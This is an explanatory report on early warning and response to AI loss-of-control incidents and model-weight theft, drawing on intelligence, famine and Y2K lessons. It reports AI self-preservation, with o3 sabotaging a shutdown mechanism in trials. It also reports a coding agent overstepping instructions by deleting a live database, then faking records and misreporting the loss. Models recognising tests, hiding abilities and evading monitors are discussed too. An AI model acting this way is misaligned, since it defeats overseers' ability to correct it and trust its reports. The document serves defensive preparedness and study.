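The jump to 62% depends on the two alerts being independent. Suppose both read the same log, and an unusual backup job can set off either. If the second alert fires in half of the ordinary weeks in which the first has fired, and still in 80% of theft weeks, the probability of theft after both fire is only 6%. If the second always fires when the first does, the probability stays at 4%. Grabo called this hazard "false confirmation", in which the same information arrives from several apparently independent sources but has a single origin. Sharing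 a log also makes it easier to miss a theft. Two independent alerts would both miss only 4% of attempts, but if they share a log, a thief can disable both by switching it off.

An accepted warning also changes the probability that an alert is real. If credible intelligence raises the expected rate of theft attempts from 1 week in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that a single alert reflects a real attempt rises from 4% to 29%. A security team that learns of the warning should therefore take the same alert more seriously. If the board accepts the warning but never passes it on, the team will keep treating each alert as almost certainly false.

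Whether 4% is high enough to act on depends on how burdensome the action is and how much harm it would prevent. Grabo thought that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. She also reports studies in which people understood words such as "probably" and "likely" quite differently, even after discussing the evidence together at length. A watcher should therefore report a number or a range, even a rough one.

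### Two starting lists

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They say that an AI system trying to get resources beyond its limits can be detected through odd calls to software interfaces, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission and attempts to send data out. Most of these signs would also appear when a human thief copies model weights. The lists below combine these signs with the steps in the weight-theft pathway and with other behaviour the paper describes. The roles are suggestions, and a real list would name people instead.

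Signs of weight theft:

| Sign | Common innocent cause | Watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Someone logs in to an account that can read the weights from an unfamiliar device or place | Travel, a new laptop | Identity and access team |
| Someone asks for access to the weights without an obvious need for it | A change of project | Owner of the weight store |
| A person or program reads the full set of weight files outside a scheduled job | An unplanned backup or deployment | Storage engineer |
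| A machine that holds weights sends a lot of data to a new address | A new supplier | Network engineer on duty |
| Logging stops on a machine that holds weights | Maintenance | Security officer on duty |
| Near miss: a control blocks a copy of the weights and nobody can explain the attempt | A faulty script | Security officer on duty |

Signs of a control incident:

| Sign | Common innocent cause | Watcher |
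|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a tool, website or account that its task does not need | Vague instructions | Team that runs the agent |
| An agent seeks wider permissions, or uses a password that nobody gave it | The task needs more access than its author realised | Identity and access team |
| An agent changes a log, a monitor or a shutdown script | Its task includes maintaining those files | Security officer on duty |
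| An agent's account of its work does not match the system logs | An ordinary mistake in a summary | Reviewer from outside the team |
| A model or its training settings change without a record | Someone forgot to log the change | Head of training |
| Near miss: a reviewer or a permission check stops an agent from exceeding its limits | Limits that nobody had explained clearly | Incident lead |

Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than incidents. A company whose model weights have never been stolen can't measure how often an alert fires during a successful theft, but it can count how many of last year's blocked attempts set off the alert and how often the alert fired in ordinary weeks. It can then replace the invented numbers in the example with rough estimates from these counts.

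### Agreement on the signs

The lists would be more useful if developers and governments agreed on what belongs in them. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on the best warning signs, on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on how safeguards might affect those capabilities. It also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Detection depended on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little checking by independent evaluators. The report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

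According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's emergency law has four phases, including "surveillance and warning", and a Chinese standards body, TC260, has adopted them for AI emergencies. But officials still need to know what to look for during the surveillance and warning phase.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues address part of RAND's complaint. They drew up seven indicators of loss of control from interviews, two crisis simulations and four closed meetings with developers and researchers. The indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only looked right in training) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. They are combined into warning levels from 0 to 5, which describe the state of AI in general, unlike an organisation's own watch level. At level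 1, the signs appear only in research, as when OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials by Palisade Research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

Level 4 is harder to apply because it isn't clear whether all of its criteria must hold. They include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. In a 2025 case described in the same paper, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this kind of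 behaviour. This case alone would put the world at level 4 if any one criterion is enough, but it would count as an isolated incident at level 2 if all are necessary.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) offers a simpler test based on whether people can reverse the situation. They still can at level 3, but may be losing that ability at level 4. The Replit case falls below level 4 by this test because the company contained it quickly. This test is better, though a watcher may only learn whether something was reversible by trying to reverse it. *Q&A* takes no position on the current level, and it warns that by level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use and acting faster than people can respond.

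### A score that predicts failures

A list of signs leaves open how to combine them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to do this with a single score. They divided the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They split these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, measured them with 29 tasks, and multiplied the three results:

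risk score = motive × capability × evasion.

Multiplying the three factors gives a model a high score only if all of them are high, and it can give two models the same score for different reasons. A model with factors of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.072, and so does one with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, but the second needs a better monitor more urgently than the first.

To test the score, the researchers placed 13 models in 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 versions of each. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and an AI monitor did not catch it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual models in individual scenarios, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates. The score is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting which situations will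 lead to failures.

The 0.84 correlation is encouraging, but the evidence behind it is limited. With 13 models, its 95% range runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the real uncertainty is larger because five of the models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The study tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but developers had released stronger ones by the time it appeared. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that simple multiplication leaves out finer interactions between the factors, and that simulations are not real losses of control.

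Another weakness of the scenarios is that their failure rates partly measure obedience to bad orders. In one published example, the researchers instructed the agent to hide a copy of an attack program before deleting the original, whereas in a control incident the agent acts without such an order.

A developer can still use the score to decide which models to watch most closely, and for what. When the researchers told the monitor that one model was especially prone to deception and persuasion, that model's failure rate fell from 32% to 30% overall, and from 48% to 37% in scenarios where agents competed with each other. These gains were modest but took little effort. Even a perfect score would describe only a model's general tendencies, so someone would still have to notice when an agent is exceeding its limits.

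### How a watch list fails

The most basic failure is having nobody responsible for an indicator. Grabo describes new kinds of data that arrive in a crisis and go unread until it is too late because no analyst is assigned to them. Splitting the evidence between groups can be just as harmful. Before the Paris attacks of 2015, according to the KCSI article, French services had "staggering" amounts of information pointing to a major attack but cooperated too poorly to put it together. A developer could easily repeat this mistake by having safety researchers read what an agent writes while security engineers read the network logs. Neither group would then notice if the agent lied about a connection it made. Somani and colleagues point out that anyone can modify and run an open-source model without monitoring, so the signs of a control incident may appear on a machine that nobody is checking.

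Adding more indicators makes the list harder to watch. If ten independent alerts each fire in 2% of ordinary weeks, a company gets a false alarm about every five weeks. With 200 such alerts, it gets about four a week, and two or more fire in about 91% of ordinary weeks. The 62% in the example therefore applies only to two particular alerts chosen beforehand, not to any two from a long list. A developer should add an indicator only if it has a high likelihood ratio, because weak ones are likely to make watchers pay less attention to the rest.

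Watchers can also explain signs away one at a time. Suppose the theft example has three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Any one of them raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.5%, so an engineer who finds an innocent explanation for each will nearly always be right. All three together raise it to 11%. Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israeli intelligence saw daily drone activity and operatives placing explosives along the border, as well as the training assaults. By one account in the KCSI article, senior officers disregarded the reports because they assumed that Hamas would avoid provoking a counterattack. AI companies could make a similar assumption. Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches".

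Grabo recommends keeping a chronology of signs of every type, including unexplained ones. An engineer who closes an alert as harmless would still enter it, so that the next person can see it is the third that month. Entries should count for less as they age, because any large company will collect an alarming number of oddities over enough time. A week without an alert is also evidence. In the example, it lowers the probability of a theft attempt from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

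An absence of warning signs is much less reassuring when an AI model can tell that it is being observed, because it may recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. Suppose a test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time, but the model recognises nine tests in ten and passes all of those. The test then exposes it only 8% of the time, so a clean result is almost worthless as evidence of safety. Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested were generally good at recognising their situation, with an average score of 0.71 out of 1. The models scored far lower for hiding their abilities (0.18) and for sabotage (0.21), so recognising a monitor didn't usually lead to acting against it. However, these scores also come from tests, which a model capable of hiding its abilities might have recognised.

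Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring after release. Signs from real use are harder for a model to fake, because permission checks and network logs record what an agent did rather than how it answered. But these signs appear later, when the agent may already have access to customers' systems. A developer that finds its first sign then will have to respond without time to prepare.

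## Agreeing in advance what each level of warning sets off

With a good watch list, an engineer might notice a possible theft of model weights within minutes. But if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond, the engineer has to wake a manager, who has to find an executive, who will ask how certain the engineer is. In the earlier example, the engineer should be only 4% certain after a single alert.

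A trigger is a stated condition that sets off an action agreed in advance. Monnier and colleagues list unclear triggers as one reason governments respond late to signs of conflict, and call for clear thresholds for action. A calibrated warning-response system has several triggers at different levels. Weak signs set off steps that need few resources, and the steps need more as the signs get stronger, so readiness rises with the level of warning. Wohlstetter recommended this finer range of responses after studying Pearl Harbor.

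### Steps short of a full response

Leaders can begin with a decision rehearsal, which takes only a few hours. The people who would have to decide assume the warning is right and work through their options, what each would cost, who would object, and what they would want to know before deciding.

Executives at an AI developer might rehearse the decision by imagining two independent theft alerts at three in the morning and asking whether they would take the model offline. They may discover that the lawyers don't know what the company owes to customers it cuts off, or that the heads of security and sales disagree about how likely a theft must be before the company acts. The officers who argued for 90 minutes over what "unambiguous warning" meant discovered their disagreement before a war. Once a rehearsal has settled what leaders want to do, an exercise can test whether their staff can do it.

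The table lists suggested steps that an AI developer or a government could take, grouped by cost. Each organisation would have to estimate its own costs.

| Cost | An AI developer could | A government could |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Rehearse the decision; keep logs for longer; check the duty roster; ask other developers whether they have seen the same sign; help large customers plan for a day without the model | Rehearse the decision; ask agencies and developers what they know; name a lead official; check that emergency contacts still work |
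| Moderate | Limit access to the weights to a few people; cap outbound transfers; suspend agents' access to outside accounts | Put response staff on call; brief banks and power companies; release reserve money |
| Drastic | Take the weight store offline; stop all agents; withdraw a model or delay its release | Disconnect affected public services; seek the suspension of a model |

A credible warning is enough to justify steps that take little money or effort, even without a probability estimate. Some of these steps also make the drastic ones less disruptive. For example, a company loses less by shutting down its model if its customers know how to manage without it for a day.

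### How likely the harm must be

For steps that cost real money, leaders need to decide how likely the harm must be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *A* the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. An organisation that acts pays *C* whether or not the threat is real. If it doesn't act, it loses *p* × *A* on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile if

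*p* × *A* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *A*.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. A farmer can use it to decide whether a frost forecast justifies spending the night protecting the orchard.

Suppose a theft of weights would cause an avoidable loss of $500 million. The developer can restrict access to the weights, at a cost of $5 million in lost work, or shut the model down, at a cost of $100 million. The thresholds are

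restriction: $5 million ÷ $500 million = 1%

shutdown: $100 million ÷ $500 million = 20%.

After one alert, the probability of theft is 4% and the expected avoidable loss is $20 million. This loss is four times the cost of the restriction but a fifth of the cost of the shutdown, so the developer should restrict access and leave the model running. After two independent alerts, the probability is 62% and the expected loss is $310 million, which exceeds the cost of either measure.

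This arithmetic assumes that each measure is the only one available. If the restriction would save $300 million, the shutdown adds only $200 million, and its threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The shutdown is still worthwhile at 62%. But if the restriction would save $450 million, the shutdown adds less than it costs, so it is not worthwhile at any probability. A developer should judge each expensive step by the loss that would remain after the cheaper ones.

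### The price of acting in vain

A developer that acts on a 4% chance of a real attempt will act unnecessarily about 96% of the time, and it has to budget for that. In the example, the alert fires in 2% of ordinary weeks, or about once a year, so unnecessary restrictions cost about $5 million a year. The alert catches a real attempt about once in 24 years, but each catch saves $500 million, so the average saving is about $21 million a year.

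The policy is sound, but it won't seem so to the people running it. A security chief who stays for five years has about an 81% chance of never seeing a thief caught because of the alert. Unless the board has approved the expected waste in writing, someone will eventually cancel the policy as a failure.

Attaching the wrong action to an alert can be very expensive. If a single alert triggered the shutdown, unnecessary shutdowns would cost about $104 million a year, five times what the policy would save. If the shutdown required both alerts, an unnecessary one would happen about once in 48 years, costing an average of $2 million a year, and the policy would save about $17 million a year.

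Adding alerts can also make a good policy cost more than it saves. Ten alerts that each set off the restriction would waste about $52 million a year, twice what the company would save by preventing every theft.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody may know the exact value of *p*, but a range is often enough. If the security team puts the probability between 2% and 10%, the restriction is worthwhile and the shutdown isn't, whatever the exact value within that range. A range from 0.1% to 30% is too wide to decide either question. For such cases, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

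The rule also depends on gains and losses averaging out over time, as they do for a farmer who faces frost every spring. A company can't average out a loss that bankrupts it, and it can't recover stolen weights. Leaders should act at a lower probability than the rule gives when the harm is permanent and the action is temporary, such as a restriction they can lift next week. They should be slower to take actions that are hard to undo, such as withdrawing a product whose customers will leave for good.

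The rule gives the wrong answer for society when the person applying it bears only part of the loss. If the developer would bear a fifth of the $500 million, its avoidable loss is $100 million. The threshold for the restriction then rises from 1% to 5%, so a single alert no longer justifies it. The threshold for the shutdown rises to 100%, so the company would only break even by shutting down even if theft were certain. A developer should therefore count losses to outsiders when it sets its thresholds, and someone outside the company should check the figure.

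### Somalia, 2010 to 2012

Food crises are a good test of whether institutions act on forecasts because they develop over months and specialists track them routinely. In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a monitoring unit hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began warning of a crisis in Somalia. Over the next 11 months they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies, according to Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012). In March 2011 they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

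The warnings had no visible effect on funding. The UN's appeal for Somalia had received $309 million by 20 July 2011, when the UN declared famine in two regions. A month later it had received $625 million. The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

Donors had seen the warnings. The Australian foreign ministry's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011* concluded that they "were recognised but not acted on". Australian officials in Nairobi and Canberra saw early in 2011 that conditions were worsening and tried to secure money. They obtained about $9 million for Somalia and Kenya before famine was declared. Within five days of the declaration, the government had announced packages worth $67 million.

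The evaluators give reasons that also apply to other accepted warnings. Somalia had been through bad periods before without famine, and agencies may have become used to counting on the next rains. Officials who expected a crisis may not have expected one this large.

Donors did in effect have a trigger, the declaration of famine, but it came far too late. The UN declares famine only when at least 20% of people have almost no access to food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. By then, much of the harm that the money could have prevented has already happened. One donor told Bailey that a February warning that poor rains could bring an extreme crisis was "not useful to unlock resources".

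For *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning services, and found that officials had good personal reasons to wait. An official who pays early for a crisis that never comes has wasted public money, and anyone can trace the decision to them. If they pay late, they share the blame with every other donor, and if they pay early and prevent a famine, they can't prove that it would have happened. In the terms of the cost-loss rule, the official bears much of the cost of a false alarm and almost none of the loss from a famine. Bailey concludes that delay is often politically rational, and that the long lead time of famine forecasts also leaves room for buck-passing.

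The rule itself favoured early action. Bailey used cost estimates for droughts in two nearby areas from a study for the British government. In the Wajir district of Kenya, early action would cost $85 million and a single emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. Donors could therefore act early by mistake three times in Wajir, or almost eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency response would cost. This puts the probability threshold for acting early at about 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia. These thresholds optimistically assume that early action would make the emergency response unnecessary, but they leave out the value of the lives saved.

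An earlier trigger might not have been enough in Somalia, where legal restrictions could still have blocked funding. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas, and under US law aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group. Aid to the region had fallen by half between 2008 and 2011. US officials agreed on a way around the restrictions at about the time of the famine declaration, according to the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, so the declaration alone doesn't explain the jump in funding.

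### Paying out on a forecast

Since then, aid agencies have tried to act on forecasts without an official first having to decide whether to believe them. Under anticipatory action, donors and agencies agree on a forecast threshold, a plan and a source of money before the season begins, and the money goes out when the forecast crosses the threshold.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied flood aid in Bangladesh that was released using two triggers. The first, for readiness, was met on 4 July 2020, when models gave a better than even chance that the Jamuna River would reach a level expected once in five years. It set off only low-cost work. Staff of the UN's World Food Programme began phoning poor households on existing lists to check names and payment details. A week later, a five-day forecast crossed the second threshold, 0.85 metres above the official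 danger level, and the agency had to pay. More than half of the 23,434 households that received money had it by 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. In the previous year's flood, cash had arrived 100 days after the peak.

The households that received the money, roughly two weeks' worth of food spending, were more likely to evacuate people and livestock and to buy food in advance. Three months later they reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction, and their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. They were compared with households on the same lists that missed out because they lacked a working account with the one payment company the agency used. Because this was not a randomised trial, the two groups may have differed in income or other ways that the researchers couldn't check. The comparison households also never received cash from the programme, so the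 results show the value of cash before a flood compared with none, rather than the value of paying sooner.

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, tested the effect of timing alone. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of the flood peak or at least a month later. A few weeks after the flood, before the later payments, households in the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption, and were less depressed and more satisfied with life. These differences disappeared once both groups had received the money.

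In Bangladesh, a third group waited about two months for its money, which let the researchers check whether the effect of early cash had worn off by the time the others were paid. It had not, as the early group still had better food security than the waiting households.

These benefits are modest, and other trials have had mixed results. In a randomised trial by the International Rescue Committee in north-east Nigeria, people who received cash before a flood used fewer harmful ways of coping, and invested more, than people who received it afterwards. A study in Bangladesh described by the Anticipation Hub did not find the expected falls in borrowing or harmful coping.

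None of this research settles how low a trigger should be. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients before a flood that did arrive, so they could not measure the cost of paying out on a wrong forecast. That cost is also unusually low for cash aid, because a poor family can use the money even if the river doesn't flood. A developer that shuts down its model over a false warning loses business and gains nothing in return.

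Somalia fared better in later droughts, though there was no automatic trigger. In January 2017 analysts projected a famine, and donors committed or paid $570 million over the next four months, compared with $202 million over the previous four. After a warning in April 2022, funding rose from $366 million to $1.1 billion. Neither drought became a famine, which the Feinstein researchers attribute partly to the extra money. They also think lessons from 2011 partly explain the prompt response in 2017.

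Outside Somalia, officials' discretion produced weaker results. The Feinstein researchers compared funding before and after eight famine warnings issued between 2016 and 2022 and found that it rose after only three, two of them in Somalia. Part of the reason is that donors fix most of their spending long before a warning arrives. Kim (2026) found that official food alerts in Afghanistan brought a rapid increase in aid, but the increase faded after a few months and fell far short of what people needed. A trigger should therefore release enough money for the whole response.

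### Safety frameworks as triggers

AI developers have written their own triggers in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI distinguishes "High" from "Critical" risk, and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". In the versions Mengesha reviewed, the companies promised to withhold or halt deployment if the required safeguards were missing. They also named who would decide and which documents the decision required.

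Anthropic acted on such a trigger on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. They included filters against dangerous weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls, among them limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights.

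This is a good way to write a trigger, because Anthropic acted when it lacked proof of safety instead of waiting for proof of danger, as the commanders at Pearl Harbor did. It could act on the day of release because its staff had already built the safeguards. But companies can change triggers they write themselves. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, so the trigger required less than it would have a few weeks before.

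California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026, but the commitments in these frameworks have become easier to relax. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy. It dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Competition helps to explain the change, but a trigger that depends on rivals' behaviour is least likely to work during a race, when the public most needs it.

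Even a framework that a company follows exactly covers only part of readiness. Its triggers depend on what a model can do, usually as measured in tests, rather than on what the model is doing or what is happening to it. They specify which safeguards a developer should build before release, but not how the engineer on duty should respond to an alert.

Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks for concentrating on prevention and neglecting how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. He lists events that the frameworks have no explicit trigger for, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. The developer, its cloud provider and the government would each have to act without knowing what the others intended.

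He proposes a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A participant could post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own threshold was met.

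The case for sharing plans draws partly on experiments with games about climate change, in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the danger point lies, cooperation collapses, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A laboratory game is only a rough guide to how rival companies behave, and nobody has tested the registry. Mengesha warns that companies might file plans they can't carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. Still, exchanging plans would take little effort, and two organisations with incompatible plans would discover the conflict before an incident.

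### Fixed triggers, judgement and false alarms

The usual objection to low thresholds is that they cause false alarms, which lead people to stop listening. The evidence for this is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on decisions to evacuate.

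Both studies concern members of the public, who can ignore a warning. In a company, where an engineer on duty has instructions to follow, the greater danger is probably that false alarms create pressure to relax the standard, as Mengesha mentions. A manager who has apologised to customers for two unnecessary shutdowns will want a higher threshold. If the company has agreed on a trigger and an allowance for mistakes, the manager can at least show that it expected some. This would also have helped the aid officials Bailey interviewed, who feared for their careers if they paid out on a forecast that proved wrong.

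Fixed triggers also can't cover events that nobody imagined and, unlike flood thresholds, they can be deliberately evaded. A thief who knows that large transfers set off an alarm will send small ones, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Developers should therefore tell outsiders that triggers exist, and let an auditor see them, without publishing the exact thresholds for detecting theft. They also need to revise the thresholds often, because a limit suited to last year's model may not suit this year's.

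It is probably best to automate the minor steps and have people decide on the drastic ones by a deadline. Bailey's 2012 report recommends a similar approach to famine, in which plans begin with measures worth taking whether or not the crisis comes and add larger ones at agreed decision points. His later report adds a "crisis calendar", which shows when each measure is appropriate and whether agencies can still deliver it in time. For the theft of model weights, such a calendar would have to be measured in minutes, since cutting the connection is useless once all the files have been transferred.

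A developer's rule for the two theft alerts in the example might then read as follows:

- **One alert:** the security officer on duty restricts access to the weights at once, without asking anyone, and informs the head of security.
- **Both alerts in the same week:** the officer also calls the two executives who can order a shutdown. Either of them may order it or refuse it, and must record the reason.
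- **No decision within 15 minutes:** the officer shuts the model down.
- **Standing down:** the restriction ends when the team has found and dealt with the cause of the alert.

The 15-minute limit is an example, and a company should set its own by measuring how quickly someone could copy its weights. The default is harder to agree on, because it lets a junior employee spend $100 million when two executives don't answer the phone. Without it, the model would keep running and the copying would continue while the employee waited for an answer.

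## Giving someone the authority, money and time to act

A rule that lets a security officer shut down a model when two executives don't answer the phone is useless if the officer's orders have no authority. The company's rules may reserve that decision for the chief executive. The cloud provider that hosts the model may not take instructions from someone it doesn't know, and customer contracts may forbid a sudden cut-off.

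A plan also fails when nobody has the job of making it work. In January 1998 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had less than two years to repair computers that might misread the year 2000. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the agency had no central management for the repairs, no complete list of its critical systems, no overall strategy and no schedule. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the FAA then set up a strong office to lead the work and had made excellent progress by September 1999.

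### What an owner needs

The owner of a plan is the person who is accountable for whether the capability exists and works. A committee can advise the owner but can't fill the role, because it can't be reached at short notice in the middle of the night.

The owner needs legal power to act. Inside a company, the owner needs a signed delegation that lists the permitted actions, such as cutting network connections, suspending a model or spending up to a stated sum. The company also needs contracts in which customers and cloud providers accept a sudden suspension. A government official usually needs a statute, because a company that would lose $100 million by switching off its model will ask for the legal basis of the order.

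The owner also needs a budget they can spend now, because a board that has approved a programme "in principle" may have committed only to discussing it further.

If the owner answers the phone within 15 minutes nine times out of ten, one alarm in ten reaches nobody in time. Naming two equally reachable deputies reduces that to one in 1,000, but only if the three people's absences are unrelated. All three may be at the same company retreat, or may depend on a phone system that an intruder has disabled.

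Some decisions will exceed any owner's authority, so the owner needs a direct route to whoever can make them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose employees think its new system threatens national security, but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. Inside a company, the route to the top should not run only through the executives responsible for the release schedule, because they have the most to lose from a delay.

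### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that read 00 as 1900 would get ages, expiry dates and the order of records wrong. This became known as the Y2K problem. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a British retailer's stock system that, in the late 1980s, reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat as nearly 90 years old. Martyn Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on Y2K.

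Awareness of the Y2K problem came well before action. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations in which 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. Most of the people who understood the danger therefore didn't control the budget. Only 8% of the organisations had fully audited their systems. In the United States, only 21% of the main federal agencies' critical systems were ready by May 1997.

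In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate Y2K work and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalls telling agency heads that they could send anyone they liked to the council, as long as the person knew the agency well and could make decisions on the spot. He met the defence secretary, the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA every month. He advised governors and company presidents who knew nothing about the problem to ask at every senior staff meeting how the Y2K work was going.

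Koskinen had to persuade private companies, but lawyers were telling them not to exchange information about their repairs. Cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law, and a company might be sued if its information proved wrong. Koskinen took the problem to Congress, and a law giving companies limited protection took effect in October 1998, more than a year before the deadline. AI developers that want to compare theft alerts may get similar advice from their lawyers, and it would be better to find out before a theft.

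In the same month, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for problems agencies discovered late. The White House budget office reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it, which was quick for a repair programme but would be far too slow during an incident. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems without this money and the freedom to move its own resources around. Agencies could also rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay or pension, and offer up to 25% extra pay to people likely to leave.

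Agencies had to report their progress every quarter from May 1997, and a House subcommittee graded them on report cards. From January 1999, the council's industry groups also published quarterly reports. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40% finished would cause panic. Koskinen replied that the admission would make people more likely to believe the industry when it later said the work was complete. By December 1999, the budget office reported that 99.9% of critical federal systems were ready. Auditors also examined the work, and Defense Department auditors alone issued more than 200 reports.

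Some systems failed anyway, but the preparations limited the damage. The Defense Department lost the use of a satellite intelligence system and relied on backup procedures until 3 January. An FAA system that warns of dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours.

The fixed deadline of 1 January 2000 made all of this easier, because nobody could argue that there might be more time. A company that expects someone to steal its model weights has no such date, so it has to set its own deadlines, and someone outside the project has to check whether it met them.

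### Was the spending necessary?

Koskinen called his position "the greatest bag holder job in the world", because he expected people to blame him for a disaster and ask what the fuss was about if there wasn't one.

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He cites spending estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and up to US$500 billion for the world. His best evidence is that Italy and Eastern Europe had no serious failures, although Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have fixed systems only after they failed, except for a few critical ones.

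Defenders of the spending have two main replies. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software makers sent corrected versions to customers worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Basil Logan, the chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission, told Barton of the New Zealand Herald that countries such as Russia and Bulgaria depended less on technology. Quiggin answers that Italy had computers everywhere, and that shared fixes can't explain much if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices. He seems to be right about Italy, but by his own account it worked on its critical systems, so its experience supports a smaller programme rather than none.

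Tests also found a few real faults. Thomas reports that the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three machines, would have malfunctioned. Kraft could not have known which ones without testing them, and a faulty controller would have forced it to stop a production line. When Chrysler set one factory's clocks forward to the end of 1999, the security system let nobody in or out.

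Quiggin also argues that the evidence by mid-1999 should have settled the matter. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures in 1999 and 55% in 2000. Since there were no reported failures of critical systems in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is too confident, because if failures occur independently, seeing none in a year is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to three. Scaling by 55 ÷ 35 gives an expected number of up to about five critical failures in 2000. The record for 1999 also included systems that people had already repaired.

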